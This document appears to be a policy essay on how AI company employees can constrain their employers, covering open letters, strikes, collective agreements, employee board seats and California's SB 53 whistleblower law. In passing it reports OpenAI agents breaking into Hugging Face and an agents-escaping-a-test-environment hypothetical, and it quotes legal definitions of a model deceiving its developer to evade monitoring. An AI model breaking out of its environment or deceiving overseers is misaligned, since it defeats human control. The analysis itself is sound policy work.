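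Google and OpenAI made deals with the Pentagon anyway. The agreements reportedly do not allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. These limits sound close to what the first letter's signatories wanted. But the companies have no right to control or veto how the government uses their models, so they could do little if it ignored them. The letter may not have influenced the wording, since Google describes the limits as a consensus that government and industry already shared.

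In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for a collective slowdown in AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

The difference in response probably has more to do with the demands than with the number of signatures. To meet the first letter's demands, Google would have had to risk losing a valuable customer and facing the kind of retaliation Anthropic had suffered. A company that endorses a collective slowdown doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree to slow down too.

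The July letter may still have had some effect. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic delayed early training of its next model in November. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave companies another reason to be cautious. Staff gained no enforceable rights from any of the letters.

### Why a threat needs enough people

Suppose a company has 20 engineers working on its next model and needs at least nine of them to finish on time. Staff want it to give up a military contract worth $200 million. If 12 engineers stop work, the model is late and the company loses $300 million, so it would rather give up the contract. If only 11 stop, the other nine can still finish on time, the company loses almost nothing, and the 11 may lose their jobs.

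Each engineer therefore wants to know what the others will do. If each has a 50% chance of joining, independently of the rest, the chance that at least 12 join is about 25%. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 89%. A union ballot can help by showing how much support there is. A conditional pledge can also help, because each engineer promises to stop work only if at least 11 others make the same promise.

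Automation weakens the threat to stop work. If AI lets the company finish on time with only five of its 20 engineers, 16 would have to stop to cause a delay. Even if each still had a 70% chance of joining, the chance of getting 16 would be about 24%. Staff could therefore lose most of their power well before the company could do without all of them, even if they were as determined as before.

A successful strike may also fail to achieve its purpose. If a rival takes over the contract, the military gets its model anyway, and engineers who expect this have less reason to risk striking. Palantir, for example, took over Project Maven from Google. Maven has since reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

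To prevent this, staff at rival companies would have to refuse the work too. British law makes that difficult to organise, because a union loses its legal protection if it calls a strike at one company to support workers at another. Staff at OpenAI's London office would need their own trade dispute with OpenAI. The DeepMind organisers hope that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their approach. One organiser told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are becoming more open to organising, but this claim is second-hand and includes no numbers.

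### Whether letters are worth signing

The case against open letters is that they show sympathy without doing the company any harm. Someone who signs may not be willing to stop work, and executives know this. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2026 hundreds signed a letter, but Google went ahead. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Executives who ignore one letter without consequences also have less reason to worry about the next.

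Lovely acknowledges that rivals could pick up work that Google refuses, but he argues that there is "immense power in examples and precedents". The DeepMind campaign gives this some support, because staff are demanding the return of a promise that protesters won in 2018 and Google has since withdrawn. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had always worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue.

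The sceptics are right that a letter is not a safeguard. It is useful mainly because people learn from it who else agrees with them, which could raise an engineer's chance of joining a strike from 50% to 70%. Organisers can build on that by soon asking signatories for something more demanding, such as joining a union or making a conditional pledge. American employees should get legal advice before signing, because labour law may not protect them from dismissal over a letter about customers rather than their own working conditions.

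### What a collective agreement would keep

Even if Google recognised the unions and accepted all their demands, the unions probably couldn't sue if it closed the ethics body a year later, unless the agreement was in writing and stated that it was legally enforceable. British law otherwise presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable.

Terms that become part of each employee's contract are safer. In 1983 the Court of Appeal ruled against British Gas, which had ended a collective bonus scheme and stopped paying its meter readers' bonuses. The bonus had become part of their individual contracts, so the company could not remove it without their consent. A right to refuse work could last in the same way for people who already had it, but Google could leave it out of new contracts once the collective agreement had ended.

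After three years, Google could ask for a ballot on whether to end recognition, or ask the Central Arbitration Committee to redraw the bargaining group if staff numbers had changed substantially. If the group no longer existed, Google could apply at any time. A separate rule lets employers with fewer than 21 workers end recognition, but Google has thousands in Britain, so the rule wouldn't apply even if DeepMind's research staff almost disappeared.

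In the United States, most terms on mandatory subjects stay in force after an agreement expires, until the two sides reach a new one or a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, the employer can impose its final offer. Terms on permissive subjects, which would probably include an ethics body, generally lapse when the agreement does. An employer also has no duty to bargain with a union over a group that has permanently shrunk to one person.

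Of the staff's demands, the right to refuse a project has the best legal chance of success, but automation would weaken it most. The right restrains Google only while it needs the employee who refuses. If an AI system can do the work, a manager can respect her refusal and give the job to the system. A no-harm commitment or an ethics body with power over contracts could still restrain Google when it had very few researchers, but staff probably can't force Google to bargain over either.

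Staff would have to persuade Google to agree voluntarily, and to do so while a strike would still be expensive for the company. The agreement should say that it is legally enforceable and run for a long fixed term. The CWU could then sue even if few researchers were left, because it also represents workers in other industries. But a union with few members at DeepMind might not want to pay for the case, so the agreement should also give an outside safety organisation the right to sue. English contract law allows this. In return, staff could offer not to strike over these issues while the agreement lasts, much as the dockworkers did in 1960.

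## Seats for employees on the board

A company's board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Staff who elected one of its members would have a say in those decisions without having to strike. Codetermination laws give employees this right in many European countries, but American and British law do not, so most staff at AI companies would have to negotiate for it.

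### Who elects AI companies' directors now

No frontier AI company is known to have an employee-elected director. At Anthropic, a trust and the founders together elect every director (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). OpenAI's non-profit appoints the company's directors. Shareholders elect the board of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and the organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board. Google met another demand, to stop forcing harassment claims into private arbitration, but did not add the representative. The organisers' demand was not motivated by AI safety, and they did not specify who would choose the representative. The DeepMind unions want an independent ethics body but have not publicly asked for a board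 seat. Staff at other companies may have asked for one in private.

OpenAI's staff had strong bargaining power in November 2023, when they threatened in a letter to leave unless Altman returned. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* reports that 505 of them, more than 70% of the company, signed it. They also wanted every director to resign and two new lead independent directors to be appointed, and they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Taylor became chair, but the staff hadn't asked for a right to choose directors, so they had no formal say over the next vacancy.

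### What a director can do

If an employee-elected director at a Delaware company hears that managers skipped a safety test, she can ask for the records and question the chief executive at a board meeting. She can also vote against releasing the model and vote to replace the chief executive, but the other directors can outvote her on both.

An employee director would have a broad right to information, because Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. But a board can give sensitive work to a committee she doesn't sit on, and it can withhold legal advice from her once her interests openly conflict with the company's. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An employee director would need a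 guaranteed place on a committee like that.

She would also have the same legal duties as the other directors. Delaware directors owe care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever elected them. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, they must also weigh the company's public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. A director could therefore vote for an expensive delay without breaching these duties, but her colleagues could usually vote for release too, since courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

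Confidentiality is a bigger problem for staff who hope to learn from having a director, because she generally could not tell them or the public what she heard in the boardroom. Venture capital funds deal with this by getting a company to agree that the director they appoint may share information with the fund. Staff could ask for a similar agreement that lets their director share information with the company's embedded evaluators.

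### How German codetermination works

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Workers' representatives hold one-third of the supervisory seats at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and one-half at larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026).

Workers with half the seats still have less power than shareholders, who keep a tie-breaking vote. If all ten workers' representatives on a board of 20 oppose closing a factory and all ten shareholders' representatives support it, the board votes again. If it ties again, the chair gets a second vote and the closure passes by 11 to 10. The chair nearly always comes from the shareholders' side, because their representatives choose the chair if no candidate wins two-thirds of the whole board. The workers' side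 may also split, since its ten members include three from trade unions and at least one senior manager.

Coal and steel companies have had a stricter version since 1951, in which staff and shareholders have equal numbers of seats and a neutral member breaks ties. An AI company could copy this by giving the deciding vote on safety questions to someone both sides accept.

### What economists have found

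In 1994, Germany stopped requiring stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of board seats if they incorporated after 10 August that year. Those that already existed had to keep their worker directors, which made it easy to compare similar companies under different rules. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded just before and just after the change. It also looks at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed, in case older companies paid differently because of their age.

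Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Jäger and Schoefer write that the results rule out an increase of more than about 4%, while estimates of the pay advantage from union membership in the United States typically run from 10% to 20%. Worker directors also did not change pay inequality within companies.

The German companies with worker directors invested at least as much as the others, although critics had expected worker directors to damage investment. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into pay and perks. It is less clear whether the companies with worker directors invested much more. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an early version of the study, reported that their long-term capital stocks were 40%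 to 50% higher, but Jäger and Schoefer now describe their capital intensity as "slightly higher".

Finland gave workers a right to representation in 1991 at companies with at least 150 employees. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies just above that size with smaller ones before and after the reform. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose by more, while any gain in job security was small. However, Finnish companies and their workers could negotiate the form of representation, and the result was often closer to information sharing than to shared control. The study therefore supports listening to staff more strongly than it supports giving them votes.

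In Norway, Christine Blandhol and co-authors (2020) found that people at companies with worker directors earned more and had steadier incomes. But those companies were also larger and more unionised. Among companies of similar size and union membership, worker directors made little or no difference to either.

Jäger and Schoefer also compared whole countries, using ten major reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income, though these estimates are much less precise than those from the company studies.

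### What this says about safety

None of these studies measured whether a company took fewer risks with other people's lives. Their most relevant point is Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation for the small effects, that shareholders can almost always outvote workers' representatives. One employee director at an AI company probably could not stop a release worth billions, since representatives with a third of the board seats could not win workers a noticeable pay rise.

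The studies' findings on wages are a poor guide to how employee directors would affect release decisions. German supervisory boards do not set wages directly, and industry-wide agreements cover about half of German workers, so employee directors had little opportunity to change pay. An AI company's board, by contrast, could vote directly on a release. The studies weaken the argument that employee directors are dangerous for the business, although they caution against applying European results directly to the United States.

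Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board but did not stop the company from selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. One scandal cannot prove that worker directors never help, because the disasters they prevent don't make the news. But directors cannot vote on something nobody has told them about, and an AI company's managers could hide a bad test result just as Volkswagen's engineers hid the software.

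### How to create a seat in the United States

Shareholders elect the directors of a Delaware company, so staff would need a special class of shares with the right to elect one. These shares need not pay dividends or have any market value. When Anthropic listed, it authorised a similar class, Class E, for employees other than the founders. Class E shares carry no economic rights and vote "only on certain limited matters", according to the company's registration statement. Those matters do not include electing directors, but Anthropic could amend its charter to let Class E shareholders elect one.

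Delaware law would give the seat a fair amount of protection:

- If a class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove her without cause.
- An amendment that takes away the class's special rights needs the consent of most of the class, as well as the usual approvals.
- A shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide a disputed election.
- The charter can give one director extra votes on chosen subjects, such as weakening the company's safety policy.

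Delaware courts have allowed companies to use a merger to remove the rights of a class of stock when the charter protected those rights only against amendments. A company could therefore merge with its own subsidiary and adopt a new charter with no employee seat. It could also keep the seat but dilute the employees' vote by expanding the board from seven directors to 15. To prevent this, the charter should cover mergers and reincorporation in another state, and guarantee employees a fixed share of board seats.

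The people who would have to agree differ from company to company.

| Company | Who chooses the directors now | Whose agreement staff would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four, and a general vote that the founders control elects three | The board and the founders |
| OpenAI | The non-profit that controls it | The non-profit |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet controls the company, and Alphabet's shareholders elect the parent's board | Alphabet's board and, in practice, its founders |

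Anthropic's charter is still fairly easy to change after its listing. The founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so outside shareholders can neither pass an amendment on their own nor block one that the board and founders support.

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general require its non-profit to keep the power to appoint directors. The non-profit could promise to appoint whoever wins a staff election without giving up that power. But it could stop honouring the promise unless the promise was part of a contract with staff.

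DeepMind's staff have the hardest task. Alphabet could easily remove an employee from the board of its British subsidiary, because it owns the subsidiary and British law lets a majority of shareholders remove a director. The subsidiary's directors also don't decide which customers Google sells to. A seat on Alphabet's board would be much more useful, but its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares Google gives its staff mostly carry none.

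Even a well-protected seat carries only one vote. Suppose staff elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, the founders elected two and the trust elected four. The employee director could cast the deciding vote if three of the trust's directors wanted to delay a release and the fourth sided with the founders' two. If all four of the trust's directors agreed, her vote would make no difference. She might still change their minds, especially if she understood the technology better than they did.

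### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets outsiders choose most of its board without a staff vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors and carries no right to profits. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The four in office in October were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

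*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating committee. The Standard notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The notice lets her object to an appointment but not veto it.

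The trust's main advantage over a staff-elected seat is that it would work just as well if Anthropic had ten employees. It also controls a majority of the board, while staff could realistically hope for only one director. Its Class T share has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

But the trust's power is indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or replace directors who were not. Popular AI adds that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. No public evidence shows that they have ever removed a director over safety, so nobody knows whether they would.

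Trustees who choose each other may also drift away from what staff wanted. According to thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An economist or a physicist can learn about AI risk, but part-time trustees will depend heavily on what the company and its evaluators tell them.

According to thezvi, employees and founders share the power to overrule the trust. If the employees' part in that power comes from Class E votes, and people lose those votes when they leave, automation would make the trust less secure, because the founders would have fewer employees to persuade as the workforce shrank. Staff should find out whether people who leave keep their votes before treating the trust as permanent.

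Staff could also make a modest request now, to nominate a trustee. One of the trust's five seats was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus, and the trustees could let staff nominate someone for it without changing the charter or asking shareholders. That would give staff a voice in choosing most of the board, though only until the new trustee's term ended.

### What happens when the electorate shrinks

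Employees' right to elect a director stays in the charter even if nearly all of them leave, but the remaining voters may be people management picked. Suppose 4,000 employees have a vote when the company creates the seat. Five years later, AI does most of the work and 400 employees remain, 250 of whom joined after the seat was created. A candidate needs 201 votes, so the newer employees could elect a director by themselves. Without breaking any rule, management could have hired them partly for their loyalty and turned difficult employees into contractors, who have no vote.

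If an employee director must remain an employee to hold her seat, the company can remove her from the board by making her redundant. The charter should let her finish her term, with pay, after she leaves the company.

The company could fix the electorate by permanently giving the vote to everyone it employed on a certain date. In the example, the 150 original employees who remained would make up less than 4% of the 4,000 voters, so management would have little influence over the result through hiring. Former staff could choose a director they trust without knowing what the company is doing now, because she would have access to current information.

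Letting former employees vote creates other problems. Some would work for rivals. Many would lose interest, and if only 1,000 people voted, the 150 still on the payroll would have up to 15% of the votes. The company could also offer people money to surrender their voting shares, much as newspapers tried to buy back printers' job guarantees. The charter should forbid such sales and bar candidates who work for a competitor.

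**Outside trustees.** Staff could instead elect the first few members of an independent trust, which would then appoint the director. The seat would no longer depend on an electorate that could shrink, but staff would lose control over later appointments. They could reduce the risk of the trust drifting from its purpose by letting different outside bodies, such as universities and safety organisations, choose one trustee each. Staff would have to choose those bodies carefully, because a body that relied on the company for funding could be as easy to influence as an employee.

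It seems best for former staff to elect the seat's holder during the first 10 or 15 years, while many of them still understand the company and care about its promises, and for the seat then to pass to outside trustees. The charter would have to set the handover date in advance. Otherwise the company could wait until few people were paying attention and negotiate something weaker.

### Whether staff would choose a cautious director

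Staff might elect a director who protects their jobs and share value and gives little attention to the public. This would be normal, since German workers elect directors partly to represent workers' interests.

The German wage results are only partly reassuring. Worker directors did not enrich their colleagues at the company's expense, but possibly only because they lacked the votes. At an AI company, employees' interests in their jobs and their shares could also conflict. An engineer who fears replacement has a reason to slow the automation of research, while one with millions of dollars in shares has a reason to speed up the next release.

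OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that staff can side with management against a board that is trying to restrain it. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion when the board dismissed Altman, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Employees also had other reasons to sign the letter demanding his return, since many trusted him and the board had barely explained its decision. If they had elected a director that year, they would very likely have chosen someone who would vote to keep him.

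Election rules could reduce the influence of money on the vote. Each person should have one vote, however many shares they own, and the ballot should be secret. The elected director should hold no shares in the company, which may mean that staff elect an outsider. An outsider with a fixed salary would also find it easier to oppose a popular chief executive than an engineer hoping for promotion would.

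Employee seats on the board would not guarantee caution, because staff who believe their company must beat a reckless rival could sincerely vote for speed. Staff who want a director for safety reasons should therefore ask that the seat come with a narrow veto, so that the company cannot weaken its safety policy or skip an agreed test without the director's consent. Even a director with ordinary views would then have to approve any such change in her own name. Founders will resist this veto more than they would resist a single vote out of seven.

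## California's SB 53

A state law binds a company even if its founders and shareholders object, and they cannot repeal it themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to publish safety rules and follow them. It also protects some employees who report a danger of mass casualties, even if their company has broken no law.

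### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must publish and follow safety rules.

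An employee may not know whether her company qualifies, because few companies publish how much computing power they use for training. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. The list is probably longer now, since companies have kept training bigger models.

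Covered employees have the strongest protection. They are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
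- A company loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Courts have not settled how broad this definition is. A security engineer who guards the weights manages the risk of theft, so she may well qualify. An engineer who makes training runs faster may not, even if he is the first to notice that a model is behaving dangerously. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could limit the group to specialists in catastrophic risk.

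### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. She needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so the law still protects her if she turns out to be wrong.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The company's model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

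- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and from information that is already publicly available elsewhere.

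The employee can take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to tell the company first.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger before it hurts anyone, provided the danger is big enough. The San Francisco Public Press makes the law sound weaker than it is by reporting that employees have protection only after somebody has suffered harm, unless they predict a huge catastrophe or report a violation. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines who counts as a covered employee and does not limit what that employee can report.

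SB 53 bans any rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making such reports, as well as contracts that prevent reports protected by California's older whistleblower law. A company must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a permanent notice at work and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and get them to acknowledge it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

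OpenAI's old exit agreement would be only partly illegal under these rules. The company could not use it to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not stop a company from banning public criticism. The law doesn't mention equity, though cancelling someone's shares because she made a protected report would probably count as retaliation.

### When a broken promise becomes a violation

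California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protected employees in every industry who told a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about conduct they reasonably believed was illegal. But much of what worries AI staff is legal, as the right-to-warn signatories had complained. SB 53's sponsors, whose argument appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), added that a safety hazard in an older industry probably breaks some existing rule. Before SB 53, an engineer who reported that an AI company had skipped a test it had publicly promised would have had little protection.

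SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to address ten topics, including dangerous capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. If a company commits in its framework to a test before each release and then skips one, it has broken state law. An employee in any job can then report the violation under California's general whistleblower statute.

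The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters less than it first appears. A software engineer outside the safety team is protected if she tells the Attorney General about the skipped test. But if the company ran every test it promised and she discovers that the model is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for, she probably has no protection for reporting it unless she is a covered employee.

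Employees can also report that a large developer has done any of the following:

- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless it acted in good faith and reasonably
- released a new model without publishing the required report on its risks
- failed to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
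- failed to send that office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The Institute for Law & AI calls this wider range of reportable problems the law's major success. It also expects a side benefit, that a company that reports an incident will have good reason to tell its staff, who might otherwise assume it stayed silent and report it to the Attorney General.

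SB 53's weak point is that each company writes its own framework. The company must review it every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody outside has to approve the change. A company could drop an inconvenient test, explain why, and leave employees with no violation to report. Anthropic gave a long public explanation when it removed its pause pledge in February 2026, and SB 53 would let a company remove a pledge from its framework in the same way. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are harder to break.

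A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A single maximum fine would not deter a company that could save $50 million by skipping a test, though repeated violations or bad publicity could cost the company more.

### Proving retaliation

Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A month later the company dismisses her, saying that she mishandled confidential files. If she sues, the case has two steps:

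1. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. She has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not. The report need not be the main reason.
2. If she succeeds, the company must show that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard that requires a high probability.

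If the jury sees a 60% chance that the report contributed to her dismissal and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she passes the first step. Courts don't put a number on clear and convincing evidence, but 65% is unlikely to be enough, so she would probably win. If the company only had to show that its explanation was more likely than not, she would lose.

The general statute uses the same two steps. In 2022, in a case brought by a former employee of the paint maker PPG, California's Supreme Court held that workers suing under it do not have to prove the employer's stated reason was false. They still need evidence for the first step, and the employer holds most of it, such as messages between managers. Someone who reported anonymously may also struggle to show that the company knew who she was.

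A dismissed employee can ask for a temporary court order before the trial. She must show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's action would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during any appeal. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

It is less clear whether SB 53 entitles a whistleblower to money for lost pay or a damaged career. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says it offers only court orders and legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers that covered employees can claim damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects litigation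 over the question. She notes that California employees can also sue under a separate common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy. But SB 53 does not void arbitration agreements, so a whistleblower who has signed one may have to argue the case in private.

SB 53's million-dollar penalties do not apply to retaliation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 per retaliation violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The cost of losing a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent.

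### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people could use its products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* reports that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned mode of ChatGPT that would allow erotic content. She also thought OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were not effective enough, and that the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI told her the reason for her dismissal was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

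Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the most important evidence, about the complaint and how managers discussed it, is private. A dismissal shortly before a product launch looks suspicious, but the timing would be the same if the executive had faced a genuine complaint and happened to oppose the product. Other employees raised concerns about adult mode, and there is no report that OpenAI dismissed them for it, though they may have been less senior.

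SB 53 would probably not have helped Beiermeister, because her concerns did not involve a catastrophic risk. The general statute might have, if she had told someone with authority that she reasonably believed OpenAI was breaking a law, such as one protecting children. She would then have had to show that her report contributed to her dismissal before OpenAI had to prove anything.

That October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Their case is closer to the situation SB 53 addresses. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so they may well have been covered employees. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much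 to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the firing "pretextual". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Even if Balesni is right about the reason, SB 53 might not protect him. The law doesn't protect reports to METR or similar groups because they aren't among the recipients it lists. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had reported a catastrophic risk or a violation to a manager and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

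### Who and what the law leaves out

Under SB 53, a risk of 49 deaths does not count as catastrophic, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it could do. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can protect an employee who reports a danger that threatens only one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

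The threshold is also hard to apply. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that a test environment was insecure. She could have foreseen that AI agents might break out and attack another company, as they did in July. To report this as a catastrophic risk, she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage. She might have kept quiet because she couldn't be sure a court would agree that she had reasonable cause.

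SB 53 leaves out contractors too, although AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Greenberg Traurig points out that California defines employees broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, so some contractors may be able to argue that they qualify. That argument is harder for outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators removed evaluators' protection at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can still stop them from telling a regulator about a danger. The law also does not mention former employees.

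SB 53 gives no one a right to warn the public, even if the danger is imminent and officials have ignored it, so it does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist. Going to Congress is also risky, because the law protects disclosures to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and a court might decide that a senator isn't one.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defends the narrow coverage. He told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about their trade secrets, and that unfair claims could become very numerous if too many people had protection. The Institute for Law & AI also sees some advantage in the narrow coverage, since people who manage these risks are well placed to judge them. The trade secrets argument is fairly weak, because protected reports go to officials and managers, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's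 public records law. Unfair claims are a more reasonable worry, but the reasonable cause requirement should exclude many of them.

A report is also of limited use if its recipient can't act on it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't say how many people responded, and Koch founded the group that ran the survey. Ganz and Koch hope the law will force California to build expertise. By February 2026 the Attorney General's office was setting up an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează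 un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

### How the bill changed

State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster and changed substantially before it passed.

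| | Draft of March 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies subject to the retaliation rules | Those that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who could report a danger that broke no law | All employees | Covered employees |
| Size of the danger | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
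| Cyberattacks | Any that caused harm on this scale | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | None | Yes, for large developers |

Early drafts also protected contractors, officers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted protection to safety roles. Wiener later said he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld his direct communications. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill. This does not show that Anthropic asked for narrower protection.

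The final law makes one important improvement on the March draft by requiring companies to follow a published framework. As a result, employees outside the safety team are protected when they report many failures that used to be legal. But the final law also dropped the protection for all employees who report a danger, which was a serious setback because a framework cannot anticipate every danger.

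### What part AI staff played

Staff contributed mainly by revealing the agreements companies had used to keep people quiet. Former OpenAI employees made confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements a public issue in 2024, and the bill's sponsors argued that such agreements could stop researchers from reporting dangers to the government. The three sponsors were advocacy groups, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed no union or staff organisation among the bill's supporters in April 2025.

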